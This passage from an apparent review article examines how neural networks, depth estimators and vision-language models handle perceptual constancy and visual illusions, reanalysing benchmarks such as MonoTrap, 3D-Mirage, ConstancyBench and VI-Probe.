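Biscione and colleagues repeated this kind of test on their 15 networks. They compared the pattern of activity for a reference shape with the patterns for two altered versions, one with a non-accidental change and one with a change of degree. In the best layer of each network, the non-accidental change made the bigger difference, as in people. But the gap was small, and across most layers the two changes had nearly the same effect.

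A feature that stays the same across viewpoints helps with recognising an object, but shape constancy also requires some estimate of slant. Biscione and colleagues tested for this indirectly, using line drawings from an earlier experiment. People find it easier to tell two drawings apart when the lines look like solid objects in different orientations than when the same lines look flat. The networks did not show this advantage, and some showed the reverse. Biscione and colleagues suggested that the networks were not encoding three-dimensional structure. That may be too strong, because the overall similarity of two representations can miss information that a decoder could extract. Patel and colleagues found that the frozen layers of networks trained on photographs contained most of the information a later layer needed to estimate reflectance.

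Networks also need to see objects from many angles before they can recognise objects from new angles. Biscione and Bowers had earlier tested seven standard networks and found that, after learning an object in one view, none automatically recognised it in another, even when the object had only moved to a different part of the picture. When they first trained the networks on other objects that moved or rotated, the ability carried over to unfamiliar objects, but only partly for rotation in depth, the case that matters for shape constancy.

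There is stronger evidence that networks rely on local contour at the expense of overall form. Biscione and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baker and Elder showed people and networks silhouettes of familiar objects. Some silhouettes were intact. For a second version, Baker and Elder cut the silhouette in two and flipped the top half, which left two adjacent pieces. For a third, "Frankenstein" version, they slid the flipped half back into line with the bottom, making a single piece whose top faced the wrong way. This changed the overall shape but kept nearly all the local contour. People did much worse on both altered versions than on the intact one. The networks did about as well on the Frankenstein silhouettes as on the intact ones, and attempts to train them to use the overall shape failed.

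This makes recognition a poor measure of shape constancy. Suppose a network labels a plate correctly from above and from a low angle. It may have estimated the slant and inferred that the plate is round. Or it may have responded to the smooth, closed, curved rim, which appears in both pictures and requires no estimate of slant. The second strategy would accept an oval dish as readily as a round plate. Distinguishing the two would require an experiment like Thouless's, using circles and ovals at known slants, along with a decoder that estimates the real object's proportions. Researchers could then calculate a Thouless ratio for shape, as Flachot and colleagues did for lightness.

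### How one network judged distance

Depth estimators are easier to test because they output distances directly. In 2019 most researchers judged them by average accuracy on standard sets of photographs. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, instead tested a network as a psychologist tests an observer, by changing one cue at a time and recording the response.

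Their subject was MonoDepth, which other researchers had trained on KITTI, a set of images taken from a moving car. Two cues were likely to be useful on such images. One is the size of a familiar object:

Z = f × H / h

where Z is the distance, f the camera's focal length in pixels, H the object's real height and h its height in the image. The other is the height in the picture at which the object touches the road:

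Z = f × Y / y

where Y is the camera's height above the road and y is how far the contact point lies below the horizon. Suppose f is 700 pixels. A car 1.5 metres tall with an image 70 pixels tall is 15 metres away by the first formula. With the camera 1.8 metres above the road and the wheels 84 pixels below the horizon, the second formula also gives 15 metres.

In real images, a car's size and vertical position both change with its distance, so van Dijk and de Croon created images that separated the two cues. They cut cars out of some KITTI images and pasted them into empty stretches of road in others, at simulated distances of 1 to 3 times the original. In one set, both size and position changed correctly with distance. In another, the car moved up the image but kept its original size. In the third, it shrank but stayed in its original position.

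When position and size both changed, MonoDepth's estimates followed the true distance. When only position changed, it slightly overestimated the distance and its estimates varied more. When only size changed, the estimated distance did not change, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size.

On a flat road, a car that touches the ground at the same point in the image as a normal car is at the same distance, so if it looks a third as large, it must be 50 centimetres tall. MonoDepth's answer is therefore geometrically correct for a toy car. A person would probably give familiar size some weight, because toy cars seldom appear on roads. In an experiment by Sousa and colleagues, cited by van Dijk and de Croon, the apparent size of cubes influenced people's judgements of distance even though they did not know the cubes' true sizes and had other cues.

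Relying on an object's position in the image is risky because that position depends on the angle of the camera. Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether MonoDepth corrects for camera tilt by comparing the true horizon with the one implied by its depth map. The implied horizon moved by 0.60 pixels for each pixel of true movement in ordinary KITTI images, and by 0.71 in images cropped to imitate a larger tilt. The correction was partial, much like a person's constancy in a matching task, so the estimated distances to obstacles changed with the tilt. In the example above, if the horizon shifts by 10 pixels and the network corrects for 7, the remaining 3 could change an estimate of 15 metres to about 15.6, but one of 60 metres to 70.

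When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into the road, objects absent from the training images, MonoDepth did not reliably detect them and often continued the flat road through them. It could judge an unfamiliar object's distance if there was a strong edge where the object met the ground. MonoDepth is a small network by today's standards, and newer models have trained on far more varied images, so these weaknesses may be gone. Repeating the experiment on newer models would test this.

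*Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compares depth networks with people on street and indoor photographs. It collects human depth judgements at 16 points in each photograph and correlates them with each model's estimates after removing the effect of the true depth, so the correlation rises only if people and the model err in the same way at the same points. Some models reproduced part of the human pattern of error, such as a tendency to compress large distances, but a more accurate model did not necessarily make more humanlike errors.

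### Flat pictures that look deep

Another line of work uses paintings, posters and screens that look three-dimensional to people. Three recent datasets collect such scenes.

In *Stereo Anywhere*, Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues (2024) introduced MonoTrap, a set of 26 scenes with flat patterns designed to look like holes in walls and floors or like transparent surfaces. They photographed each scene with a pair of cameras and measured the true depth with LiDAR, which times reflected laser light.

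*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of almost 3,000 scenes and about 200,000 images. The five types of illusion are paintings on walls or floors, printed pictures, videos playing on screens, holograms, and mirrors or glass. Most of the images come from web videos and are used for training. These images had no measured depth, so Yao and colleagues ran a depth estimator, marked the illusion by hand and replaced the estimate there with a flat plane fitted to the surrounding surface. The test images have more reliable depth, measured by laser. They consist of 617 frames from 72 real scenes and cover paintings, pictures and screens.

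Both studies tested single-image models, which estimate depth from one photograph, and stereo models, which use two taken from slightly different positions. Many single-image models give depth only up to an unknown scale and offset, so researchers fit those two numbers to the measured depth before scoring. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true distance, using the more lenient fitting method for the single-image models.

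| Model | Images used | MonoTrap | Yao and colleagues' test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One | 28% | 14% |
| Depth Pro | One | 21% | 9% |
| VGGT | Several | not tested | 13% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Two | 5.0% | 4% |
| Stereo Anywhere (Bartolomei and colleagues) | Two | 3.5% | not tested |
| Fusion model (Yao and colleagues) | Two | not tested | 3% |

On a wall 2 metres away, a 28% error is 56 centimetres and a 3.5% error is 7 centimetres. With the usual fitting method, the MonoTrap errors of the two single-image models rise to 53% and 48%, because the false depths distort the fit for the whole picture. Bartolomei and colleagues caution that comparing the two types of model was not their main aim, but the gap is too large to come from the scoring.

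VGGT and a similar model, Dust3R, can use several views of a scene, but their errors on these pictures (13% for VGGT and 25% for Dust3R) were closer to those of single-image models. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards what a single view suggests. Stereo models avoid this bias because their design forces them to match points between the two images and calculate depth from the shift.

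### Photographs without measured depth

The third dataset, 3D-Mirage, comes from *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025). It contains 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that look three-dimensional. About 80% of the scenes are outdoors and about 40% are on pedestrian walkways. The photographs have no measured depth, so Nguyen and colleagues outlined each illusion by hand and scored how far the estimated surface inside the outline departs from smoothness.

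The score relies on second differences. Three neighbouring points with estimated depths of 5, 6 and 7 lie on a smooth slope, and their second difference, 5 − 2 × 6 + 7, is 0. Depths of 5, 8 and 7 form a bump, and the second difference is 5 − 2 × 8 + 7 = −4. The main score adds up the largest such values inside the outline, and a lower score is better. To calibrate it, Nguyen and colleagues compared pictures containing the illusion with versions that had it edited out. The score was about 54 without the illusion and 861 with it.

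All the estimators tested scored far above that baseline, from 460 for a small version of Depth Anything to 2,083 for DepthFM. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995.

Nguyen and colleagues also cropped each photograph in four ways to remove some of the surroundings, and measured how much the estimate for the same patch changed. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly estimated a flat road from the whole image but large obstacles from the painted section alone. This resembles the effect of Holway and Boring's tunnel, which also removed information about the surroundings. The result suggests that a model's estimate for a flat surface can depend heavily on the camera's field of view.

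### How well the fixes work

Each of the three groups proposed a remedy. The two that use stereo combine it with single-image estimates, because stereo also has weaknesses. It cannot match points on a blank wall, and in a mirror it matches points in the reflection and places them behind the glass.

Stereo Anywhere contains one branch that compares the two photographs and another that uses depth maps from Depth Anything V2. During training, Bartolomei and colleagues randomly corrupted one branch or the other, so that the model had to learn when to disregard each of them. On MonoTrap, it had a smaller error than RAFT-Stereo, the model it extends (3.5% against 5.0%), although the depth maps it received were badly wrong. On a separate set of mirrors and transparent objects, the share of pixels that were off by more than 2 pixels dropped from 17.8% to 9.0%. (The error here is in disparity, the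 sideways shift of a point between the two photographs.)

Yao and colleagues use a vision-language model to judge which source to rely on in each part of the picture, with prompts that ask about reflective and transparent materials. This did not help on flat pictures, where 26.7% of pixels had a disparity error of more than 2 pixels, compared with between 23.5% and 25.5% for four ordinary stereo models. It did help on transparent objects, where it reduced the share from at least 66.6% with stereo alone to 56.8%. The fusion model is therefore more useful for glass and mirrors than for painted holes, where stereo was already doing well.

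Nguyen and colleagues kept to a single input image and retrained part of Depth Anything V2. They added a small set of adjustable weights, about 1.2% of the original number, and trained on 421 of the scenes. The training penalised bumps inside the outlined illusions, pulled the estimates there towards smooth surfaces fitted to the surroundings, and penalised any departure from the original model elsewhere. On the 3D-Mirage benchmark, the main score fell by 94%, from 995 to 59, and the instability between full and cropped views fell by 87%. On Yao and colleagues' test set, which the retrained model had not trained on, its average error was 3%, against 14% for the original, although the researchers again fitted the scale to the measured depth.

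A model that outputs a blank, flat depth map for every picture would get a perfect score, so a good score alone is not enough to judge the remedy. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the whole image-processing part of the network without these precautions, the score fell even further, to 28. But the model then chose the nearer of two points correctly in only 58.5% of cases on a standard test, where guessing would give 50%. Their recommended version chose correctly in 96.1% of cases, so it had kept its general ability.

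For a vehicle, the more important question is whether the model can still detect small real bumps. A model trained to flatten suspicious patches of road might also flatten a pothole, a kerb or a speed bump. Nguyen and colleagues did not test for this and list it as future work. About 40% of their photographs contain real objects or people on or near the illusion, and they excluded these from the region to be flattened, but a person standing on a painting is much easier to separate from it than a shallow hole in the road.

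### What the two kinds of depth experiment can tell

By moving and shrinking cars separately, van Dijk and de Croon identified the cue a network relied on and found that its strategy differed from people's. The illusion datasets do not separate cues in this way. A painted hole combines perspective, shading, texture and shadows, which all suggest depth, so an error on it shows that the network relies on some of these cues but not which ones. Researchers could combine the two methods by removing the shading or the converging lines from a chalk drawing that a depth estimator misjudges, then checking which change eliminates the error.

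People also see depth in the painted hole, at least when they look at a photograph of it. By Gregory's reasoning, a system that uses perspective and shading to estimate depth should be fooled too. The three datasets compare models with the true surface, not with people's judgements, so they cannot show whether the models err by the same amount as people or in the same parts of the picture. A single-image network also cannot get more information about the scene, so it is fairer to compare it with a person looking at a photograph than with one standing on the pavement.

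The person on the pavement can usually correct the error. Artists design these drawings for one viewpoint, so they look distorted after a step to the side. Close up, the images from the person's two eyes also match a flat surface rather than a hole. A robot with two cameras, or one that compares its images as it moves, could in principle correct the error in the same way.

In *Dynamic Corridor Illusion in Pigeons*, Hataji, Kuroshima and Fujita showed that pigeons see a corridor illusion of size, and that motion parallax, the way near things seem to move faster than far ones when the viewer moves, had little effect on their size constancy. They note that the same is true of primates, including humans. Movement may therefore reveal that a surface is flat without correcting the misjudgement of size that its perspective lines cause.

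Having two eyes helps less to judge depth as distance grows. *Linton Stereo Illusion* (2024) notes that the differences between the two eyes' images fall off with the square of the viewing distance, while cues within the picture are much more stable. The same geometry limits stereo cameras. With two cameras 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 2 metres away shifts by 42 pixels between the two images. A point 30 centimetres behind it shifts by about 36.5, so a painted hole and a real one that deep differ by more than 5 pixels. At 20 metres, the shifts are 4.20 and 4.14 pixels, a difference of 0.06 pixels that a stereo model is unlikely to measure reliably.

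The good stereo results were mostly measured at short range. According to Nguyen and colleagues, MonoTrap's scenes are indoors, and Yao and colleagues' test scenes are tabletops and indoor walls. The errors of 3% to 5% therefore apply to a robot working in a room. For a painting on a road 20 metres ahead, a stereo system would have to rely on much the same pictorial cues as a single-image model until it got closer.

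## Constancy questions put to vision-language models

Vision-language models (VLMs) are easier to test than classifiers or depth estimators, because researchers can show a VLM a photograph of a bridge and ask whether the far end is narrower. The answers are harder to interpret, because a model that answers "no" may have judged the width from the picture, or it may have learned from text that bridges keep their width and only look narrower in the distance.

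### The questions in ConstancyBench

The main test devoted to constancy is ConstancyBench, from *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Haoran Sun and colleagues. They tested 155 models on colour, size and shape, using photographs, videos and animations. The benchmark has 253 images and videos but only 236 scored questions, so both numbers appear in descriptions of it.

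One colour question shows two photographs of the same bridge, one taken at night under artificial lights and the other in daylight, and the model has to say whether "the actual color of the bridge itself" has changed. GPT-4o correctly answered no, explaining that only the lighting differed. A shape question uses rotating tables, a standard laboratory task. For size, *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a picture of a bridge of uniform width that runs out to sea, where the model has to recognise that the bridge does not get narrower. The paper's benchmark, CoreCognition, covers 12 basic abilities, and ConstancyBench grew out of its constancy questions.

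In Hatfield's terms, these are "objective" instructions, because they ask about the object, not how it looks. Li and colleagues define the ability as understanding that "changes in appearances don't mean changes in physical properties". A model that has learned this as a general rule can answer the bridge questions without estimating the lighting or the distance. The three colour questions that Sun and colleagues quote in full all have the answer "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get them right. Asking the same questions without the pictures would show how often a model can answer correctly from the wording alone.

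### A bridge that really narrows

Li and colleagues tried a stronger check, which they call concept hacking. They edited the pictures in 45 CoreCognition questions so that each question had the opposite answer. In one edited picture, the bridge really does taper as it runs out to sea. A model that follows the rule will get the original right and the edited version wrong.

A careful observer can tell the two pictures apart. If a level bridge has parallel sides, its edges in the photograph point towards a meeting place on the horizon. If the bridge tapers, they point to a place below the horizon. GPT-4o nevertheless explained that converging lines created an illusion of decreasing width, which would have been correct for the original picture. (The same problem of memorised explanations arises with famous illusion figures.)

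Across all 45 pairs, most models scored above chance on both the original and the edited pictures, but below people. People did equally well on both versions, which almost no model did. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the edited pictures. The pairs cover 12 abilities, so only a few questions test constancy. They show that a model can answer such questions by rule, but not how often models do so.

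### Shape against colour and size

The average accuracy on ConstancyBench was 0.72 for shape, 0.59 for colour and 0.58 for size. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' shape constancy is clearly dissociated from the other two kinds. However, raw accuracy includes lucky guesses, which are more common when a question has fewer options. A standard correction is

(A − c) / (1 − c)

where A is the accuracy and c is the accuracy that guessing would give. A score of 0 then means no better than guessing, and 1 means every answer is right. The table applies the correction to each average under two assumptions about the format.

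| Domain | Questions | Mean accuracy | Corrected, if all yes/no | Corrected, if all four-option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 30 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Colour | 50 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Size | 156 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

If every shape question were yes/no and every size question had four options, both domains would score 0.44 and the gap would disappear. The real mix is probably less extreme, but Li and colleagues judged the formats of their 12 abilities different enough to need an adjustment for chance.

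The questions also vary in difficulty. Between 47% and 93% of models passed each shape question, and between 11% and 94% passed each size question. Even with four options, random guessing would give 25%, so on the hardest size questions most models must have favoured the same wrong answer or given no usable answer. The gap between the shape and size averages is too large to come from luck in choosing the questions, since the average for 30 shape questions with this much spread is uncertain by only two or three points. But the people who wrote the questions may have systematically written harder ones about size.

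Sun and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty with a model from item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. This cannot settle the matter, because the difficulties come from the same models' answers. If models fail size questions often, the method will rate those questions as difficult, whether the cause is the questions or the models. The formula also has no term for guessing. Human scores on the same 236 questions would help, because people's results would show which questions are hard for an observer known to have constancy.

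The domain averages must also leave out some questions that count as wrong in the overall score, probably those a model failed to answer. Janus-Pro-7B, a small open model, scored 0.98 on colour, 0.85 on shape and 0.60 on size, but 0.59 overall, and an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. The omission inflates the domain scores of models that answered only some of the questions, and it could affect one domain more than another.

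### How close the models come to people

The current version of ConstancyBench reports no human scores. An early version, which covered 33 models, had a baseline from seven college students. Sun and colleagues rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of the students answered correctly and tested the new wording on other people. This is a sensible way to remove unclear questions, but it guarantees a high human score in every domain. In the early version, they contrasted people's even performance across domains with the models' uneven performance and suggested that people may use one general mechanism while models use several. The even human scores are weak support for that idea because they partly result from rewriting the questions.

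CoreCognition provides a better comparison, based on 20 people recruited online, although its designers also rechecked questions that people consistently got wrong. On the constancy questions, people scored 90.7%, OpenAI's o1 87.8%, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B 85.3% and GPT-4o 81.2%. Constancy was one of the models' better abilities. On perspective-taking, or working out what someone else can see, people scored 92.0% and GPT-4o 43.1%.

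Sun and colleagues write that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored over 0.90 on ConstancyBench, but their results table lists 0.84 and 0.79. Only o1 is above 0.90 in the table, at 0.91.

### Model size and the claimed threshold

Larger models were more accurate on ConstancyBench. The logarithm of the number of parameters (a model's adjustable weights) explained about 28% of the variance in accuracy between models. In the early version, accuracy rose about half as steeply for shape as for colour and size, and the rise for shape was not statistically significant.

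Sun and colleagues also claim that constancy appears abruptly, at a threshold. But they fit a straight line against the logarithm of model size, which means that each doubling in size adds the same amount of accuracy. A threshold would produce a flat stretch followed by a jump. There could still be a jump, because the line explains only 28% of the variance, so the table compares models within families whose members differ mainly in size. It gives their overall accuracy on ConstancyBench, with the number of parameters in billions as column headings.

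| Family | 1 | 2–3 | 4 | 7–8 | 26 | 38–40 | 72–78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | | 0.66 | | 0.70 | | | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | | 0.54 | | 0.65 | | | 0.88 |
| InternVL2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The ConstancyBench results do not point to a size at which models in general acquire constancy. InternVL2 comes closest to showing a threshold, as its score jumps between 2 and 4 billion parameters and changes little afterwards. The score of its successor, InternVL2.5, drops from 0.56 to 0.42 between 1 and 2 billion parameters and then rises unevenly to 0.75. Both Qwen families improve with each increase in size, and Qwen2-VL already scores 0.66 with 2 billion parameters. The results include no Qwen model between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so they would not reveal a jump in that range.

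Some of the advantage of larger models may come from better reasoning or wider knowledge instead of better vision. Li and colleagues compared models trained to reason step by step with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models did better on constancy, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Reasoning could help a model use the fact that bridges do not shrink, which would raise its score without changing what it extracts from the picture.

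### The comparison with infants

Sun and colleagues also liken the models' progress to infant development. The comparison does not fit size constancy well, because size is the models' weakest domain and babies seem to have some size constancy from birth. In *Size Constancy at Birth*, Slater, Mattock and Brown (1990) repeatedly showed newborns a cube of one size at different distances. They then showed them that cube beside one of a different size, at distances that made the two retinal images equally large. The newborns looked longer at the new cube, so they must have registered something about its real size.

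Looking-time experiments cannot measure how complete a baby's constancy is, and there is evidence that children underestimate the size of distant objects until about age 10 or 11. A gradual improvement with age would only loosely resemble the models' gradual improvement with size, because the 155 models are separate systems with different training data. Testing a single model at successive points in its training would be closer to following a child's development.

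### Matching unfamiliar shapes

The early version of ConstancyBench explained the high shape scores more cautiously. Sun and colleagues distinguished minimal shape constancy, which comes from accumulating many views of an object, from robust shape constancy, which requires a single unified representation of it. They suggested that VLMs might have only the minimal kind, since they do badly at perspective-taking. One way to test this is to use shapes that a model is unlikely to have seen.

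*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests whether models can match abstract shapes. The researchers made the shapes by converting one colour channel of a photograph to black and white at a random cut-off and keeping a connected patch. Each question has four panels, and the model has to say which of panels B, C and D contains the same shape as panel A, so guessing would give 33%. The researchers varied the shapes' orientation and texture separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

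| Model | White on black, same orientation | White on black, rotated | Textured, same orientation | Textured, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 97 | 89 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 97 | 82 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97 | 90 | 73 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 98 | 78 | 58 |

People scored 100% on the hardest version. Rotation alone lowered the models' scores slightly and texture alone lowered them more, but the two together lowered them by more than the sum of the separate drops. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, lost 2 points to rotation, 22 to texture and 42 to both.

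Texture lowers accuracy partly because it makes the shape harder to find. In the textured versions, both the shape and its background have a pattern. Without rotation, GPT-4o scored 89% on these versions and 95% when only the shape had a pattern and the background stayed black. Rotating a flat shape on the page does not change its proportions, so these questions test recognition across orientations more than shape constancy, which involves slant.

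A second set of questions comes closer to testing constancy, since it uses three-dimensional objects whose viewpoint, material and lighting differ between panels. Across five versions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 88% and 98%, and people scored between 97% and 100%. Eppel and colleagues also photographed real objects coated in materials such as sand, paint and ribbon, so that only their shape stays the same. They attribute the models' relative success with three-dimensional scenes to training on real-world photographs.

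Results for materials were similar. The task was to find the same material on a different object under different lighting, which requires discounting some of the effect of the light. GPT-4o scored 91% and people 93%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62%. On matching flat textures across differently shaped patches, which people find trivial, GPT-4o scored 88% and people 98%.

### What the models seem to match

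The models did better when a shape resembled a familiar object. On the textured and rotated version, GPT-4o scored 91% on outlines of everyday things and 79% on abstract shapes, although the abstract shapes have more distinctive detail. Eppel and colleagues suspected that the models were matching verbal descriptions. To test this, they had one model describe each panel separately and gave only the descriptions to a second model, which chose the match. GPT-4o scored 77% from the descriptions and 79% from the pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68% from the descriptions and 58% from the pictures.

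They conclude that a model's internal representation of a shape contains little more than the model's verbal description of it. Similar scores do not establish this, because the two methods could fail on different questions. Gemini's result suggests that some of its errors with pictures came from comparing the panels, since its own descriptions contained enough information for a better score. The pictures contained enough information to match the shapes, since networks that Eppel and colleagues trained only for that task were nearly perfect.

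If models do rely on descriptions, ConstancyBench probably overstates their constancy for unfamiliar objects. A model can match a daytime and a night-time photograph of a bridge by recognising a bridge in both, without estimating surface colour.

### Recoloured pictures

*ColorBench* (2025) tests how VLMs handle colour, with 5,814 questions in 11 tasks. Its robustness test is the part closest to constancy. Each set in that test has ten questions, one about an original picture and nine about recoloured copies. According to The Decoder's *Researchers introduce COLORBENCH to test color understanding in vision language models*, GPT-4o's robustness score was 46.2% and rose to 69.9% when the model reasoned step by step.

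A model can get a low robustness score while making few errors. If a set counts only when all ten answers are right, a model that answers each question correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, will score about 46%. Robustness to recolouring also differs from colour constancy. A model that ignored colour would be perfectly robust to recolouring but would have no colour constancy. A constancy test changes the light and keeps the surface the same, whereas the edited pictures simulate new surface colours, which an observer with good constancy should notice.

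*ColorBench* scores correlated more strongly with the size of the language model than with the size of the vision encoder, the component that converts a picture into numbers. This fits the suspicion that larger models do better partly because of their knowledge and reasoning. However, The Decoder notes that most of the encoders had between 300 and 400 million parameters, and a range that narrow would hide most of any benefit from a larger encoder.

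### Older models

No one appears to have published scores for 2026 models on ConstancyBench, the shape and texture questions or *ColorBench*, so all of these figures describe older systems. The newest models tested on ConstancyBench date from early 2025. Since o1 already scored 0.91 on it, current models may get nearly every question right, in which case the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. The older models had much more room to improve on the edited pictures and the textured, rotated shapes, so repeating those tests would be more informative.

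## Classic illusions shown to vision-language models

The Müller-Lyer figure appears in psychology textbooks and across the web, usually with a caption explaining that the two lines are equal although one looks longer. A VLM has probably trained on many of these captions. If the model calls the lines equal, it may have compared them, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated the caption. If it answers that one line looks longer, it may also be repeating the caption.

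Memorised answers make classic illusions weaker evidence about how VLMs interpret scenes, because a model that does not interpret scenes at all could still give the human answer almost every time. Researchers who trained networks to estimate reflectance did not face this problem, because their training images contained no illusion figures. To get stronger evidence from VLMs, researchers alter the figures so that the usual caption is wrong.

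In 2023 Zhang, Pan and colleagues asked whether vision-language models perceive illusions as people do, and the benchmarks HallusionBench and IllusionVQA followed. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4V solved 31% of HallusionBench's question pairs and scored about 63% on IllusionVQA, where people scored over 91%. On *IllusionBench+* (2025), GPT-4o answered 80.59% of the true-or-false questions correctly, which was below people's score. Most models did better when the prompt told them to describe the illusion and its cause first. This may have made them examine the picture more closely, or it may only have helped them recall the caption.

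### Figures that only resemble illusions

HallusionBench contains edited figures, but Ullman (2024) notes in *The Illusion-Illusion* that a low score on it could come from either the originals or the edited versions. Ullman tested the two kinds separately, making a near copy without the illusion for each of ten well-known figures. In the Müller-Lyer copy, the lines had plainly different lengths. The copy of the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, was an ordinary duck. Nearly every figure also had a simpler control to check that the models could answer the basic question.

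Ullman gave a model one point for each human-like answer. On an original figure, the model could earn the point by reporting the illusory appearance or by saying that the figure was an illusion. On a near copy or a control, it had to report what the image actually showed. A person should get full marks on all three types of image, although Ullman did not test people.

None of the eight models matched that pattern. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the original illusions but also treated most of the near copies as illusions. When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they reported illusions in nearly all of the copies and many of the controls. Even without that phrase, they reported illusions in some controls, such as plain lines and blocks. The other five models mistook fewer of the copies for illusions, but probably not because they examined the images more carefully,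 since they also failed many controls.

The results with the added phrase are weaker evidence because the prompt was false, and a person who trusted the experimenter might also look for a trick. The results without it are harder to explain away, because someone who knows the checker-shadow figure might glance at the copy and call the squares equal, but would notice the mistake on a closer look. Ullman concludes that the models probably recognise the originals by their similarity to training images rather than by anything like human perception. The study used only ten figures and scored answers leniently, so it shows that the error occurs but not how often. It also cannot distinguish a model that failed to see the difference from one that saw it and gave the usual answer anyway.

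### VI-Probe

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tried to separate those two cases with a larger test called VI-Probe. (They are a different team from the one behind ConstancyBench.) VI-Probe covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. Each illusion comes in four main types of image, which for the Müller-Lyer figure are:

- original: equal lines with fins;
- perturbed: unequal lines with fins;
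- original control: equal lines without fins;
- perturbed control: unequal lines without fins.

The released version has 290 originals, ten variants of each perturbed to different strengths, and a matched control for every image. A model can label the original lines equal either by recalling the caption or by comparing the lines, but it can detect that the perturbed lines differ only by comparing them.

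Sun and colleagues asked about every image twice, once normally ("Are the two black lines of equal length?") and once in reverse, asking whether the lines differ. In the main comparison, a model got credit only if it answered both questions correctly. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

The paired questions also show when a model cannot handle the wording. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, gave the same answer to both forms for 46.82% of images, so its errors may have little to do with vision. GPT-5 gave opposite answers, as it should, for 92.32% of images. But both answers were correct for only 61.24% of images, and both were wrong for 31.08%.

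### The illusion multiplier

Some of a model's errors on perturbed images may come from ordinary difficulty in seeing a difference. To allow for that, Sun and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy on illusion images by the drop on controls:

R = |A(original) − A(perturbed)| / (|A(original control) − A(perturbed control)| + 0.001)

where A is the accuracy on each type of image and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% to 4.45% on the illusions, a drop of 87.27 points. On the controls, it fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, a drop of 44.31. The multiplier is 87.27 / 44.31, or 1.97. The table gives accuracies as percentages.

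| Model | Original | Perturbed | Original control | Perturbed control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 21 | 92 | 50 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 71 | 23 | 89 | 30 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22 | 14 | 74 | 11 | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues infer that the cause varies by model family, attributing a multiplier well above 1 to memory overriding vision, one near 1 to competition between memory and vision, and one below 1 to weak vision. They also find that memory influenced some of the most capable models most strongly. GPT-5 has the highest multiplier, while GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its family, has a multiplier of 0.12.

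There is strong evidence that GPT-5 relied on memory. The perturbed images and their controls contain the same differences, but adding the inducers cut its accuracy from 52% to 4%. On equal figures, the inducers lowered its accuracy by only 5 points. GPT-5 therefore tended to answer "equal" when a figure looked like a familiar illusion.

The other two categories are less convincing. With the inducers, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 21 points lower on equal figures and 22 points lower on unequal ones. That could reflect competition between memory and vision, but the extra lines could also have made the figures harder to judge. The models with low multipliers performed very differently from each other. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed at almost everything except the original controls, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score on perturbed illusions and did fairly well on the controls.

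The formula's absolute values also hide the direction of a change. Sun and colleagues report in their supplement that GPT-4o mini scored 20% on original size illusions and 67% on perturbed ones. This reverses GPT-5's pattern but still gives a multiplier above 1 (1.15). They suggest that the model had few memorised answers and relied on visual analysis. However, it scored 94% on equal figures without inducers, so good visual analysis should have scored above 20% on equal figures with inducers. Either the inducers made equal targets appear unequal to the model, as they do to people, or the model tended to answer "different" when a figure was cluttered.

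Averages over 27 illusions obscure large differences in accuracy. On the Müller-Lyer figure, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 99% on unequal lines with fins but only 32% on the same lines without them. On the Ebbinghaus figure, it scored 0% on the perturbed images.

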